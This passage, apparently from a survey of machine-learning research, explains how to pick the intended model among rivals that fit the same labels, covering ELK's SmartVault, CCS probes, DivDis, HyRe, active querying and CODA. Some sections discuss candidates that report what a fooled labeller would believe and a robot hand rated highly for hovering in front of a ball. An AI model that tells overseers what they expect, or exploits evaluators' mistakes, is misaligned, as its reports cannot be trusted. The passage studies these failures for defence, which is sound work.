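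AI assistants that help people understand more would let them label even more cases correctly. Christiano and colleagues argue that this might still not be enough, even assuming the assistants are honest. Training a network to predict how proteins fold might take far less compute than training one that can also explain the folding. With the same amount of compute, the predictor could therefore learn things that the assistants cannot teach. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model might have no variable corresponding to "diamond", in which case they could not use it to label anything in those terms.

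At each stage, the surviving candidate has to predict what a better-informed person would say, and it is wrong on fewer inputs. The method can therefore be worth using even though no list of test cases eliminates every wrong answer.

### Whether a few bits are enough

A more optimistic approach finds the candidates without labels, so that a person only has to choose among them. Burns, Ye and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method of this kind called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Each yes-or-no question appears once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and the probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. In the form given by the research group EleutherAI, the training loss is

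[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, as they should. The second term penalises uncertain outputs. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and one that outputs 0.9 for a statement and 0.1 for its negation has a loss of 0.01. Swapping those two outputs gives the same loss, so CCS does not determine which of its two groups of statements is the true one. Identifying the true group takes one bit of information, which one reliable yes-or-no answer would provide.

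Collin Burns, the paper's first author, argued in 2022 that choosing among the candidates might need only a few more bits of information, because few features of a model's activations should behave as consistently as truth does. A future model that knows more than people might represent what is true, what a person would say, and perhaps what a deceptive system would say, but it would have little reason to work out what each person believes about every question. Even if ten more bits were needed, there would be only 1,024 candidates to choose from.

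The strongest form of the argument needs no labels for the hard questions. On a question that no person can answer, the feature for "what a person would say" should be close to 50–50, while the feature for the model's own belief should be confident. The designer can then use such questions to tell the two features apart and pick the confident one. Using a simple probe might also help. If the model stores truth as a single direction in its activations, a simple probe could read it but could not carry out an elaborate calculation of what people would find convincing.

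Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested how many directions could be mistaken for truth. He ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new probe's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds, especially on UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions. For a probe trained on all the datasets together, removing the first direction lowered accuracy on that model from 92% to 91%. Combinations of these directions often worked too. Roger concluded that finding the right direction would take at least 20 bits of information, enough to distinguish about a million candidates.

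One of the CCS authors replied that the directions might all be the same feature in practice. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, many different planes can divide them and produce the same answers. The reply also cited Roger's finding that probes fell to chance accuracy after he removed the direction joining the average true statement to the average false one, which suggested that there was only one truth-like feature. A commenter then found the same effect in artificial data built with two separate predictive dimensions, so the finding does not establish that there is only one.

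For selection, the number of directions matters less than whether they give different answers on the target inputs. If all 20 agree on every target input, it doesn't matter which one is selected. But Roger used only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy, so people already had the answers. Probes that agree on those questions might disagree on questions that people cannot answer, just as the animal and background heads agree on cows in pastures but can disagree on cows elsewhere.

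There is also direct evidence that consistency can select the wrong feature. For any yes-or-no property of a question, a probe has zero loss if it outputs 1 and 0 for the question's two opposite answers when the property holds, and 0 and 1 when it does not. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* describes an experiment that added a character to the text, an anti-capitalist named Alice who always answers incorrectly about companies but correctly about everything else. About half of the probes learned the feature corresponding to Alice instead of the truth.

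The confidence test assumes that people are unsure about the questions they cannot answer, but someone watching a tampered camera may be confident and wrong, and then both features give confident answers. A labeller-predicting candidate could also give confident answers when people are unsure. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a candidate that works out which situations a person would consider possible, picks one using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness, and answers as if it were real. This candidate gives a definite answer to every question without reporting what the predictor knows.

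Getting a few bits of information can also require many labels. If a labeller errs at random 30% of the time, each label provides at most about 0.12 bits, so 20 bits would take at least about 170 labels. More labels increase the support for a candidate on inputs where it predicts the labeller's mistakes.

Later work has made label-free methods more useful without answering this objection. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues report that their algorithm is competitive with training on human labels at spotting common misconceptions, checking mathematics and judging helpfulness. People can label all three tasks, so these results do not show which candidate the algorithm would find on tasks where people are reliably wrong.

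### Modelling what the labeller believes

A mistaken label can still be informative if the designer knows what the labeller believed about the input. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) opens with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped in front of the ball, and evaluators watching the video thought it had succeeded and rated it highly. Taken literally, those ratings reward hovering in front of the ball, but a designer who knows what the evaluators believed can interpret them as ratings for grasping.

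The general version describes each behaviour by the strengths of a list of features. Let λ(ξ) be the true feature strengths for behaviour ξ, let ε(o) be the strengths that the evaluator believes are present in an example o, and let R be the weights that the evaluator gives to the features. Lang and Forré assume that scores are weighted sums, so the evaluator's feedback on o is ε(o)·R and the true value of ξ is λ(ξ)·R. The designer knows λ, ε and the feedback, but not R.

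The designer can work out the true value of every possible behaviour ξ if each λ(ξ) is a linear combination of the lists ε(o) (Theorem 2.11). The true value of ξ is then the same linear combination of the feedback scores. If nothing is known about R in advance, this condition is also necessary. When it fails, some change to R would leave all the feedback the same but alter the true value of some behaviour.

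The paper's example is an evaluator who scores blocks of code for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity, in that order. One block is valid but contains a vulnerability that the evaluator misses. Its true features are (1, 0, 0, 1), but the evaluator believes they are (0, 0, 0, 1). Suppose a vulnerability is worth −5 and validity +2. The evaluator gives the block a score of 2, although its true value is −3. If the evaluator notices no vulnerability in any other block, the scores are the same whether a vulnerability is worth −5 or +5, so a rule that rewards vulnerabilities fits all the feedback.

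One more example removes the ambiguity. Suppose the evaluator also sees a valid block with an obvious vulnerability and scores it −3. The evaluator believes this block's features are (1, 0, 0, 1), which are the true features of the first block. The designer can conclude that the first block is also worth −3, and can reject a head that predicts the evaluator's score of 2 for it. The evaluator doesn't have to find the hidden vulnerability in the first block, as long as they recognise a vulnerability in some other block.

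Prior knowledge can replace an example. In a similar case, Lang and Forré show that four well-chosen children's stories reveal how much a child values four story features. Three are enough if the designer already knows that the child's weight for scariness is the exact opposite of the weight for moral lessons.

The condition is demanding because the designer must know the true features. To correct the score of 2, the designer must know that the code contains a vulnerability and that the evaluator missed it. The method therefore helps when the designer doesn't know how much the person values something. In the SmartVault, however, the designer doesn't know whether the diamond is there, and the theorem assumes such facts are known.

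Lang and Forré relax the requirement for an exact model of the evaluator. A substitute is good enough if it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the exact model allows and itself leaves no ambiguity. They make a preliminary proposal to build one from the internal features of large pretrained models, but do not test it. A designer would still need evidence that the chosen features track what is in the code, not only what a reader would notice.

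### Questions with no settled answer

Some inputs have no correct label. Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only clear cases, such as a diamond that someone has taken from the room. But two candidate hypotheses about a concept such as liberty might agree on every case people have judged so far and disagree about a new one, such as engineered beings who want to serve but do not enjoy it. People who know all the relevant facts may still disagree about what liberty requires in that case.

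It can be hard to tell a question that more facts cannot resolve from one that is merely difficult. Suppose surgery turned a dog's body into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would look healthy but would starve, because its body could not use ordinary food. A labeller who knew no biochemistry might call the operation a success, but would change that answer on learning that the dog would starve. If labellers still disagree once they have all the information, more facts will not resolve the question.

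Collecting more labels from a divided panel does not show which head is the intended one. If 55% of a panel sides with one head, a majority vote over 1,000 labels will pick that head about 99.9% of the time. The same procedure will pick the rival just as reliably with a panel where only 45% side with the first head. The labels measure the panel's opinion, so the choice of panel largely determines which head is selected. Someone has to justify that choice on other grounds, or the system has to act without settling on one head.

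### Acting without choosing

The simplest way to avoid choosing is to average the candidates' outputs. For the cow in the desert, outputs of 0.97 and 0.05 average to 0.51, which barely favors either class. The average also depends on how many copies of each rule the ensemble contains. With one animal head and nine background heads, the background rule decides the prediction almost every time.

Averaging can work better for goals, at least if they are compatible. In the coin game described earlier, an agent could satisfy both goals with little extra effort by collecting the coin on its way to the end of the level. Combining goals that compete for resources requires giving up more of each. Suppose a system cannot determine whether its goal is happy people or videos of happy people, and each goal's reward is proportional to the resources it receives. Maximising the sum of the logarithms of the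 two rewards would then split the resources equally, so half would go to unwanted videos.

The system could also act only when all the candidates agree. In the SmartVault, it would carry out a plan only if both candidates report that the diamond will be safe. If the truthful candidate is in the ensemble and is right, the system never accepts a plan that loses the diamond, and no one has to identify the truthful candidate. But the system also rejects safe plans that look dangerous to a person. Each additional candidate can only add to the rejected plans, so a large and varied ensemble might leave the system unable to do much.

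The system can also ask a person whenever the candidates disagree, as in KWIK learning. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen et al., 2021) uses this approach in a system that imitates a human demonstrator. The system weights each model of the demonstrator by how well that model has predicted the demonstrator's choices so far.

1. Rank the models by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
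2. For each possible action, take the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability, and use whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to choose.

For the cow in the desert, with both heads still in the set, the lowest probabilities are 0.05 for "cow" and 0.03 for "camel", so the system would answer by itself 8% of the time and ask 92% of the time. For the cow on grass, with outputs of 0.98 and 0.96, it would ask 2% of the time. With two heads and two classes, the chance of asking equals the distance between their outputs, which DivDis uses as its score.

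The threshold α controls the trade-off between safety and the number of questions. If four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, a threshold of 0.1 keeps only the top two, and a threshold of 0.01 keeps all four. Setting α too low makes the system keep more poor models and ask more questions, but if α is too high, the system may drop the correct model after a run of bad luck. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the initial weight of the correct model, which the programmers have to estimate because they do not know which model is correct.

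Asking also has practical drawbacks. The system has to run every remaining model at each step, which takes a lot of compute if the models are large neural networks. A person also has to stay available, and the request may come at a bad moment. A driver who has to take over just before a collision may do worse than one who was driving all along. Warning the person a few seconds ahead would help, but it would also cause some false alarms.

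The method also depends on the quality of the person's answers. This is not a problem for imitation, where the aim is to do what the demonstrator would do. In the SmartVault case, however, wrong answers favour the labeller-predicting candidate. Suppose the two candidates start with equal weights, α is 0.001, and a tampered camera fools the person. If the truthful candidate gives the person's answer a probability of 0.05 and the labeller-predicting candidate gives it 0.95, each such answer multiplies the odds against the truthful candidate by 19. After three answers the odds are 6,859 to 1, and the system drops the truthful candidate. Because only one candidate remains, the system no longer asks the person about tampered cameras.

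## Benchmark experiments with a few correct labels

The simplest experiments on selection take their labels from a benchmark dataset and treat them as correct. This excludes labeller mistakes, so a wrong choice can come only from too few labels, unrepresentative inputs or a poor selection criterion. In the DivDis experiments of 2022, a handful of labels was often enough to choose between two heads. Gains were smaller in later experiments with larger ensembles, and some papers report the best head without testing whether anyone could identify it.

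### Choosing between two heads

In their simplest image test, Lee and colleagues joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR. In the training data, a zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck, so a head can fit the labels using either half of the image. The target inputs combine digits and vehicles at random, and the intended rule is to classify the vehicle. With active querying, one label was enough to find the better of two heads. Random querying worked with 32 labels, although fewer might have been enough.

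These numbers are roughly what the earlier calculations predict. DivDis reached just over 75% accuracy on the target inputs, where a head that reads the digit gets 50%. If the two heads' answers are independent, they disagree on half the inputs, and the vehicle head is right on about 75% of those. About 20 random labels would then reduce the chance of picking the digit head to 5%, and 32 would reduce it to about 2%, while Proposition 1 gives a figure of 141 labels.

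The single active label did better than this calculation suggests. The vehicle head was apparently right on the high-scoring inputs that DivDis queried, but the better head can also be wrong on such inputs, as in the earlier example of cows photographed from above.

Two further tests used more realistic pictures. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the usual version, about 5% of the training pictures show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. Lee and colleagues removed these, so that the background predicts the label perfectly. They made similar versions of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. In one, the label is whether the mouth is slightly open, and whether the person wears lipstick predicts it perfectly.

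The experiments compared three ways of using 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 target labels. DivDis used them to choose a head. The second method added the same number of minority examples, such as landbirds on water, to the training data and trained an ordinary model on everything. The third, Deep Feature Reweighting, trained an ordinary model and then refitted only its last layer, using equal numbers of examples from each combination of label and misleading feature. The experiments measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination the model handles worst. DivDis with 4 labels beat both other methods with 128, and it needed far fewer labels than they did even when the examples to label were chosen at random.

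The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the labels, because only DivDis had also trained on unlabelled target inputs. However, the other two methods, unlike DivDis, required information about which group each example belonged to.

In a control experiment, Lee and colleagues applied the DivDis selection step to an ordinary ensemble of two models on the fully correlated Waterbirds data. Worst-group accuracy was 36.0%, compared with 34.8% for the same kind of ensemble without selection and 82.4% for DivDis. The 1.2-point gain from selection is about the size of the reported uncertainty. Labels could do little here, presumably because both models relied on the background. They matter more when the heads differ. If one head relies on the bird and the other on the background, a random choice would pick the wrong one half the time.

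The table gives the DivDis results on all the fully correlated tasks, with two heads and 16 labels. For comparison, it includes Group DRO, a training method designed to reduce the error on the worst group. Group DRO needs minority examples, and these training sets have none. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are the misleading feature.

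| Task | Misleading feature | DivDis, average accuracy | DivDis, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: kind of bird | background | 87.6% | 82.4% | 47.1% |
| CelebA: mouth slightly open | lipstick | 90.8% | 85.6% | 59.3% |
| CelebA: attractive | smiling | 79.5% | 68.5% | 61.3% |
| CelebA: wavy hair | high cheekbones | 80.6% | 67.1% | 83.7% |
| CelebA: heavy makeup | big lips | 84.8% | 73.5% | 21.7% |
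| MultiNLI: relation of two sentences | negation words | 79.9% | 71.5% | 39.8% |

DivDis did much better than Group DRO on most of the tasks but scored 16.6 points lower on wavy hair. This could be because neither head was good or because using the labels to choose between them led to the worse one. The accuracy of the rejected head would show which explanation is right.

These are easy conditions for selection. Each ensemble has only two heads, only MultiNLI has more than two classes, and the researchers deliberately tied one known feature to the label. They also treat the dataset's labels as the truth, even for "attractive", where people can reasonably disagree about the same portrait.

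Gains were smaller on the chest X-rays described earlier, where the misleading drains occur naturally. Lee and colleagues again used two heads and 16 labels. They measured the area under the curve, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The area rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737 for patients whose treatment had not begun, but barely changed for patients with a drain, from 0.904 to 0.902.

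### Weighting the heads instead of choosing one

Choosing one head discards whatever the others had right. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, keep all the heads and use the labels to weight them. Their method, HyRe, starts with equal weights. If head k makes Lₖ mistakes on the labelled target inputs, its new weight is

wₖ = exp(−Lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ)

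and the ensemble's prediction is the weighted average of the heads' outputs. Each mistake divides a head's weight by about 2.7 relative to the others. If the animal head matches 9 of 16 labels and the background head matches the other 7, the animal head gets 88% of the weight. If it matches all 16, the weights are nearly 9 million to one, which in practice is the same as choosing the animal head.

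The main experiments use reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Each test example is a pair of answers with one marked as better. Each ensemble has 100 small heads on top of a pretrained model. To keep the heads different, each one's output includes a random function that stays fixed during training. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a suite of 27 datasets that cover chat, safety and reasoning. The label counts are per dataset, so ten labels means 270 in total.

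| Pretrained model | Original model | Equal weights | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels | Best head, judged by test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (2 billion parameters) | 84.5% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 86.4% | 87.2% | 88.6% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 88.4% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 96.4% |

The gains with very few labels are modest. With one label per dataset, the Gemma 2 ensemble did slightly worse than with equal weights, and with five it beat the original model by only 0.1 points. Ten labels closed between 42% and 66% of the gap between equal weights and the best single head.

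The temperature controls how strongly the labels affect the weights. The method divides Lₖ by the temperature before computing the weights, so a very low temperature puts nearly all the weight on the heads with the fewest mistakes. On part of RewardBench, equal weights scored 92.4%. With 20 labels, a very low temperature scored 92.9%, and the standard temperature of 1 scored 93.7%. With one label, the two temperatures did about equally well, because the very low temperature only drops the heads that got that label wrong and averages the rest. After 20 labels, the very low temperature relies on one or a few leading heads, whose lead may be luck.

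After 20 labels at the standard temperature, the weight was still spread over the equivalent of about 43 of the 100 heads, so HyRe had not identified one intended rule. This may help in matching a person's preferences, because no single head needs to capture them exactly. The best possible mixture, judged by the test labels, beat the best single head by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

Basing the weights on the number of mistakes also matters. Lee and colleagues tried HyRe with cross-entropy instead, a loss that grows without limit as a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. On the RewardBench dataset DoNotAnswer, ten labels raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% with mistake counts but only to 62.3% with cross-entropy. A single unusual or mislabelled example can make a good head's cross-entropy so large that the head loses almost all its weight.

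Retraining can make larger changes than choosing or weighting ensemble members, but it can also do more damage. On preference data from the AI company Anthropic, fine-tuning for harmlessness gave 73.3% accuracy on harmlessness and 32.1% on helpfulness. HyRe raised harmlessness accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7% and lowered helpfulness accuracy from 66.3% to 64.2%.

The better approach also depends on the number of labels. Lee and colleagues compared HyRe with fine-tuning on Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. HyRe did better with 4 and 8 labels, but fine-tuning overtook it as the number increased towards 32. In the DivDis experiments, even 128 labels were not enough for the retraining methods to catch up. The results probably differ because DivDis had already used unlabelled target inputs to train a head close to the intended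 rule. The HyRe heads had no such training, and weighting them can only produce mixtures of the existing heads.

The same limit probably explains why HyRe did not improve results on four other datasets from WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for real-world changes in data. On one of them, CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 58.1% before and after reweighting. Lee and colleagues suspect that the ensemble could not represent the behaviour needed on the new data.

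### Reporting the best head

Some papers on diverse ensembles report the accuracy of the best member without testing a way to find it. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) trained collections of up to 96 small classifiers, penalizing pairs that responded to the same features. For their main results on photographs, they report the average member, the combined ensemble and the best member according to the test labels. They call using the test labels to choose the best member oracle selection.

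One benchmark, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The models train on three of these styles and are tested on the fourth. With 64 models, the average member reached 82.9% accuracy, the combined ensemble 82.5% and the best member 84.2%. Reporting the best member's score assumes no selection error. A designer who picked a member at random would get 82.9% on average, and one with a few labels would probably score between the average and the best member.

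The best member's score can also be partly luck. Suppose 64 models all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors on 500 test images. The highest score will be about 84% on average. Real models share many of their errors, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

Teney and colleagues describe the oracle figure as an upper bound, and they tested whether it was only luck. They took the models that did best on the PACS paintings and used them to detect horses and people in a different collection of photographs. The best model trained with their penalty had an area under the curve of 0.797, compared with 0.746 for the best of 64 models trained independently, so the advantage was more than luck on the PACS test images. But they had used all the test labels to find that model, and someone with 16 labels might have picked another.

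The difference matters more as the collection grows, because extra models can raise the best score while making the best model harder to find. In another of their tasks, each input consists of four small pictures that all predict the training label, and the hardest to learn is a CIFAR photograph. When only the photograph determined the correct answer, the best of 8 models scored 55.8% on average and the best of 96 scored 61.7%. A model that relies on one of the other pictures would score 50%. If such a model and the 61.7% model disagree on half the inputs, choosing the better one with 95% confidence takes about 95 random labels, and the collection contains many other models to rule out.

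Reporting the best member is still a reasonable way to test whether training produced a useful candidate. Lee and colleagues reported the best member when they ran DivDis on the four-picture task. Their results on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI come from heads they chose with 16 labels, so those scores include any selection error.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, also selected a model before testing it. Their method, D-BAT, trains one model normally and then trains a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled inputs. They kept the model with the higher validation accuracy. This comparison is informative only if the validation data include inputs on which the models disagree. On Camelyon17, the chosen model reached 93.1% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for ordinary training.

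Pagliardini and colleagues also report the accuracy of the two models combined. The chosen model was more accurate than the combination on Camelyon17 (93.1% vs. 91.9%) and on the original Waterbirds data (88.7% vs. 87.5%), but less accurate on Office-Home (51.1% vs. 52.7%), a dataset of 65 kinds of household and office objects. This may be because choosing helps when one model has learned a misleading rule, while averaging helps when both have learned useful rules and make different mistakes.

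### Using the same labels twice

A designer usually has to choose training settings as well as a head, and using the same target labels for both means choosing among more candidates with those labels. For the original Waterbirds data, Lee and colleagues tried four values for each of two settings, which makes 16 combinations and 32 heads in all. Suppose each of 32 heads has an 80% chance of being right on any given label, and their errors are independent. With 16 labels, there is a 60% chance that at least one head gets every label right, so a perfect score would not be evidence that a head was better than the others.

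Because of this reuse, the chosen head may not be the best one, and its accuracy on the labels used to choose it is an overestimate. Measuring accuracy on separate test data corrects the estimate but does not improve the choice of head. Splitting 16 labels evenly between tuning and selection avoids the reuse but leaves only eight for each.

Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the DivDis settings with labelled training data instead. On Waterbirds and CelebA, settings with high accuracy on held-out training data also tended to have high average and worst-group accuracy on the target data. If this holds for a new task, all the target labels can be used to choose the head.

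Tuning on the test data can also make a method look better than it is. Teney and colleagues cite a review by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz of methods for generalising to new visual styles. All the methods lost their advantage over ordinary training when their designers could not use data from the new style to tune them or decide when to stop training. Teney and colleagues argue that choosing the best member of an ensemble is at least more explicit than this kind of selection.

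### Average or worst-group accuracy

Even with unlimited correct labels, a designer can pick the wrong head by using the wrong criterion. Suppose 90% of the target inputs are typical and 10% are rare. Head A is right on 98% of the typical inputs and 40% of the rare ones, for an average of 92.2%. Head B is right on 90% and 85%, for an average of 89.5%. Head A has the higher average accuracy, but a designer who cares about the rare inputs would want head B.

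The criterion for choosing training settings made a large difference in results that Lee and colleagues compiled for the original Waterbirds and CelebA data. The same problem arises in choosing a head. The table shows worst-group accuracy for DivDis and for JTT, another method for reducing reliance on misleading features.

| Method and dataset | Settings chosen by worst-group accuracy | Settings chosen by average accuracy |
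|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| DivDis, Waterbirds | 85.6% | 81.0% |
| JTT, CelebA | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| DivDis, CelebA | 55.0% | 55.0% |

DivDis was much less sensitive to the criterion. It did better on both datasets when the designer could use only average accuracy, but JTT was 26 points better than DivDis on CelebA when the designer could use worst-group accuracy.

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires knowing which group each labelled input belongs to and having enough labels in every group. In the example above, a random sample of 16 labelled inputs would include 1.6 rare ones on average, and 19% of such samples would include none. A designer could label more of the rare inputs, but only after finding a way to recognise them.

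Active querying can do some of this without group labels. On the fully correlated Waterbirds task, a head that classifies by bird and a head that classifies by background disagree mainly about waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The background head fails on these groups, so accuracy on the queried labels favours the head with better worst-group accuracy. This works only when the misleading feature causes most of the disagreement. If the heads disagree most about blurred photographs, few of the queried examples may come from the worst group.

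## Experiments on which inputs to have labelled

Active querying needed fewer labels than random querying in the DivDis experiments. In studies with other models and tasks, the results range from needing far fewer labels to making much worse choices than random labels would give. Some of these studies use the labels to choose among finished models. Others use them to retrain a single model, which is a different task but also depends on finding inputs where the rules that fit the data so far give different answers.

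### Querying by one model's uncertainty

In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a single model, rather than an ensemble, on a small labelled set. They then obtained labels for the inputs on which its top answer had the lowest probability, added these examples to the training set, retrained the model and repeated the process. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen inputs. All the models in the table had been pretrained on large general collections of images or text.

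| Task | What is rare in the training data | Total labels (roughly) | Gain in accuracy over random querying | Reduction in labels for equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: kind of bird | birds on the unusual background | 300 | 11 points | 5 times |
| iWildCam: animal in a camera-trap photograph | most species | 1,500 | 9 points | 1.8 times |
| Treeperson: whether a photograph shows a person | people near trees, buildings without people | 300 | 2 points | 1.6 times |
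| Amazon: star rating of a review | low ratings, some kinds of product | 100 | 1 point | 1.3 times |

The gain on Waterbirds came mainly from birds on the unusual background, where accuracy rose by 25 points on average. These birds made up 5% of the training pictures but a much larger share of the queries. When Tamkin and colleagues repeated the image experiments with networks that had no pretraining, active querying gave no benefit and sometimes made results worse.

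Their explanation is that pretraining makes the relevant attributes easy to separate. They trained linear classifiers to tell apart the four combinations of bird and background using the features in the network's second-to-last layer. These classifiers did far better when the network was pretrained.

A simple example shows why separable features could matter. Suppose the last layer of a network adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" if the bird looks like a waterbird and subtracts 2 if it doesn't, and does the same for a water background. On a typical photograph the two contributions add up to 4 or −4, which gives a confidence of 98%. For a waterbird on land they cancel, so the confidence is 50% and the photograph goes to the labeller. A network that represents only the background would confidently classify the same photograph as "landbird", so the photograph would not be sent for labelling,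 even though its label could correct the network. Tamkin and colleagues suggest this kind of mechanism as a possibility. They showed that separable features and successful querying occur together, but did not vary one while holding the other fixed.

The amount of pretraining also mattered on iWildCam, where active querying helped two networks pretrained on a larger collection of photographs but not one pretrained on a smaller collection. *Plex* (2022) reports similar savings with other pretrained models. Its rule queries the inputs with the smallest gap in probability between the two most probable classes. With the larger of two pretraining collections, this rule needed about 30% fewer labels than random querying.

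*Towards General and Efficient Active Learning* (2021) found, in contrast, that pretraining the network that chose which images to label made results worse at most label budgets. A different network then learned from those images from scratch. The images that one network is uncertain about may not be the ones most useful for training another. An ensemble avoids this mismatch if the queries come from disagreements among the candidates.

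### Choosing the best of many classifiers

In other studies, the classifiers are already trained and the labels serve only to find the best one. Okanovic and colleagues tested Model Selector, the weighting method described earlier, on 18 collections with more than 1,500 classifiers in total. On ImageNet, an image dataset with 1,000 classes, it needed 74% fewer labels than random querying to find the best classifier in every trial.

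Model Selector's mistakes were also smaller than those of random querying. On MNLI, a sentence-comparison task, Okanovic and colleagues compared the two methods at the labelling budget where Model Selector found the best classifier in 90% of trials. At that budget, Model Selector's choice was within 0.4 points of the best accuracy in 95% of trials, while random querying's choice was within 3.9 points in the same share of trials.

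Model Selector did worse on the Drift dataset, where the inputs differ sharply from the classifiers' training data. It needed 24% more labels than the best competing method to get within one point of the best classifier. Model Selector sets its error parameter ε without labels, by treating the classifiers' most common answers as correct and choosing the value that works best. On Drift this gave ε = 0.5, which weights right and wrong answers equally and makes the querying effectively random.

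A later method, CODA, keeps track of which classes each classifier gets wrong. Kay and colleagues designed it to work as follows.

1. For each input, add up the classifiers' outputs and take the class with the highest total as a provisional label.
2. Give each classifier a table with a row for each true class and a column for each answer. Fill it by comparing the classifier's answers with the provisional labels, mixed with a cautious default.
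3. From these tables, estimate the probability that each classifier is the most accurate.
4. For every unlabelled input, try each possible label and recalculate these probabilities. Query the input whose label should reduce the uncertainty about the best classifier the most, on average.
5. When the labeller answers "cow", go to the "cow" row of each classifier's table and add a small amount to the column for the answer that classifier gave. Then return to step 3.

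For example, suppose the "cow" row of one classifier contains 3 for "cow" and 1 for "camel", which gives an estimated accuracy of 75% on cows. Adding a full count for a correct answer would raise the estimate to 80%, and adding one for a wrong answer would lower it to 60%. CODA adds only 0.01 by default, so a correct answer raises the estimate by about 0.06 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by about 0.19. Kay and colleagues found that these partial updates made the method more stable.

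CODA was compared with other methods on 26 tasks, using more than 3,500 classifiers. It found a classifier within one point of the best with fewer than 25 labels on over half of the tasks, and with fewer than 100 on over 80%. The often-quoted saving of "upwards of 70%" is relative to the best earlier method rather than to random querying. For five of the tasks, the table gives the accuracy lost by using each method's chosen classifier instead of the best one, in percentage points, averaged over the first 100 labels. Uncertainty querying here means labelling the inputs on which the classifiers' average prediction is least certain.

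| Task | Random | Uncertainty | Model Selector | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, from paintings to real images | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.02 |
| Objects, from clip art to sketches | 2.5 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| PACS: objects in four visual styles | 2.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| CoLA: acceptable sentences | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 22.3 |

No method was reliably better than random querying. Uncertainty querying lost more accuracy than random querying on 14 of the 26 tasks, Model Selector did so on 8, and CODA did so on 4. How well a method did could also depend heavily on the task. Uncertainty querying, for example, was excellent on PACS but poor on the sketches.

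Kay and colleagues traced CODA's two worst results to classes of very unequal size. On CivilComments, the best classifier is right on 98% of the larger class but only 54% of the smaller one. CODA initially overestimated the smaller class's size and so underrated this classifier. On CoLA, it also overestimated the smaller class's size, but this led it to overrate a biased classifier. By about the 70th label, it had chosen one that gives the same answer to every sentence.

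The provisional labels are a further risk for a deliberately diverse ensemble. Removing them raised CODA's early losses considerably, so they were a large part of its success. But they don't help if most of the classifiers make the same mistake. With nine background heads and one animal head, the provisional label for a cow in the desert would be "camel", and the animal head would start at a disadvantage. Correct labels could reverse this, but only in small steps. None of the 26 tasks used an ensemble trained to contain rival rules.

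Newer work applies the same idea to language models that write free-form answers. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) defines the best model as the one whose answers score highest on average against reference answers, and selects prompts to annotate that should give the most information about which model that is.

### Candidates that are too alike

Disagreement is a useful guide only if the candidates differ where they might be wrong. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested this with ensembles of reward models trained on people's comparisons of summaries. The members all started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random starting values of the last layer and in which comparisons they trained on.

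The program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and requested a label for one of them, up to a total of 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving tried choosing the comparison on which the ensemble members disagreed most, the one with the least certain prediction, and one that a randomly picked member rated highly. None of these rules produced significantly more accurate reward models than choosing at random.

To test whether disagreement was a good sign of error, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labellers with a model trained on the full dataset, so that they knew the true probability of each answer. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 ensemble members and 0.36 with 42. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they came from a single pretrained model. They tested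 only one kind of task, and random querying may be unusually hard to beat on that task.

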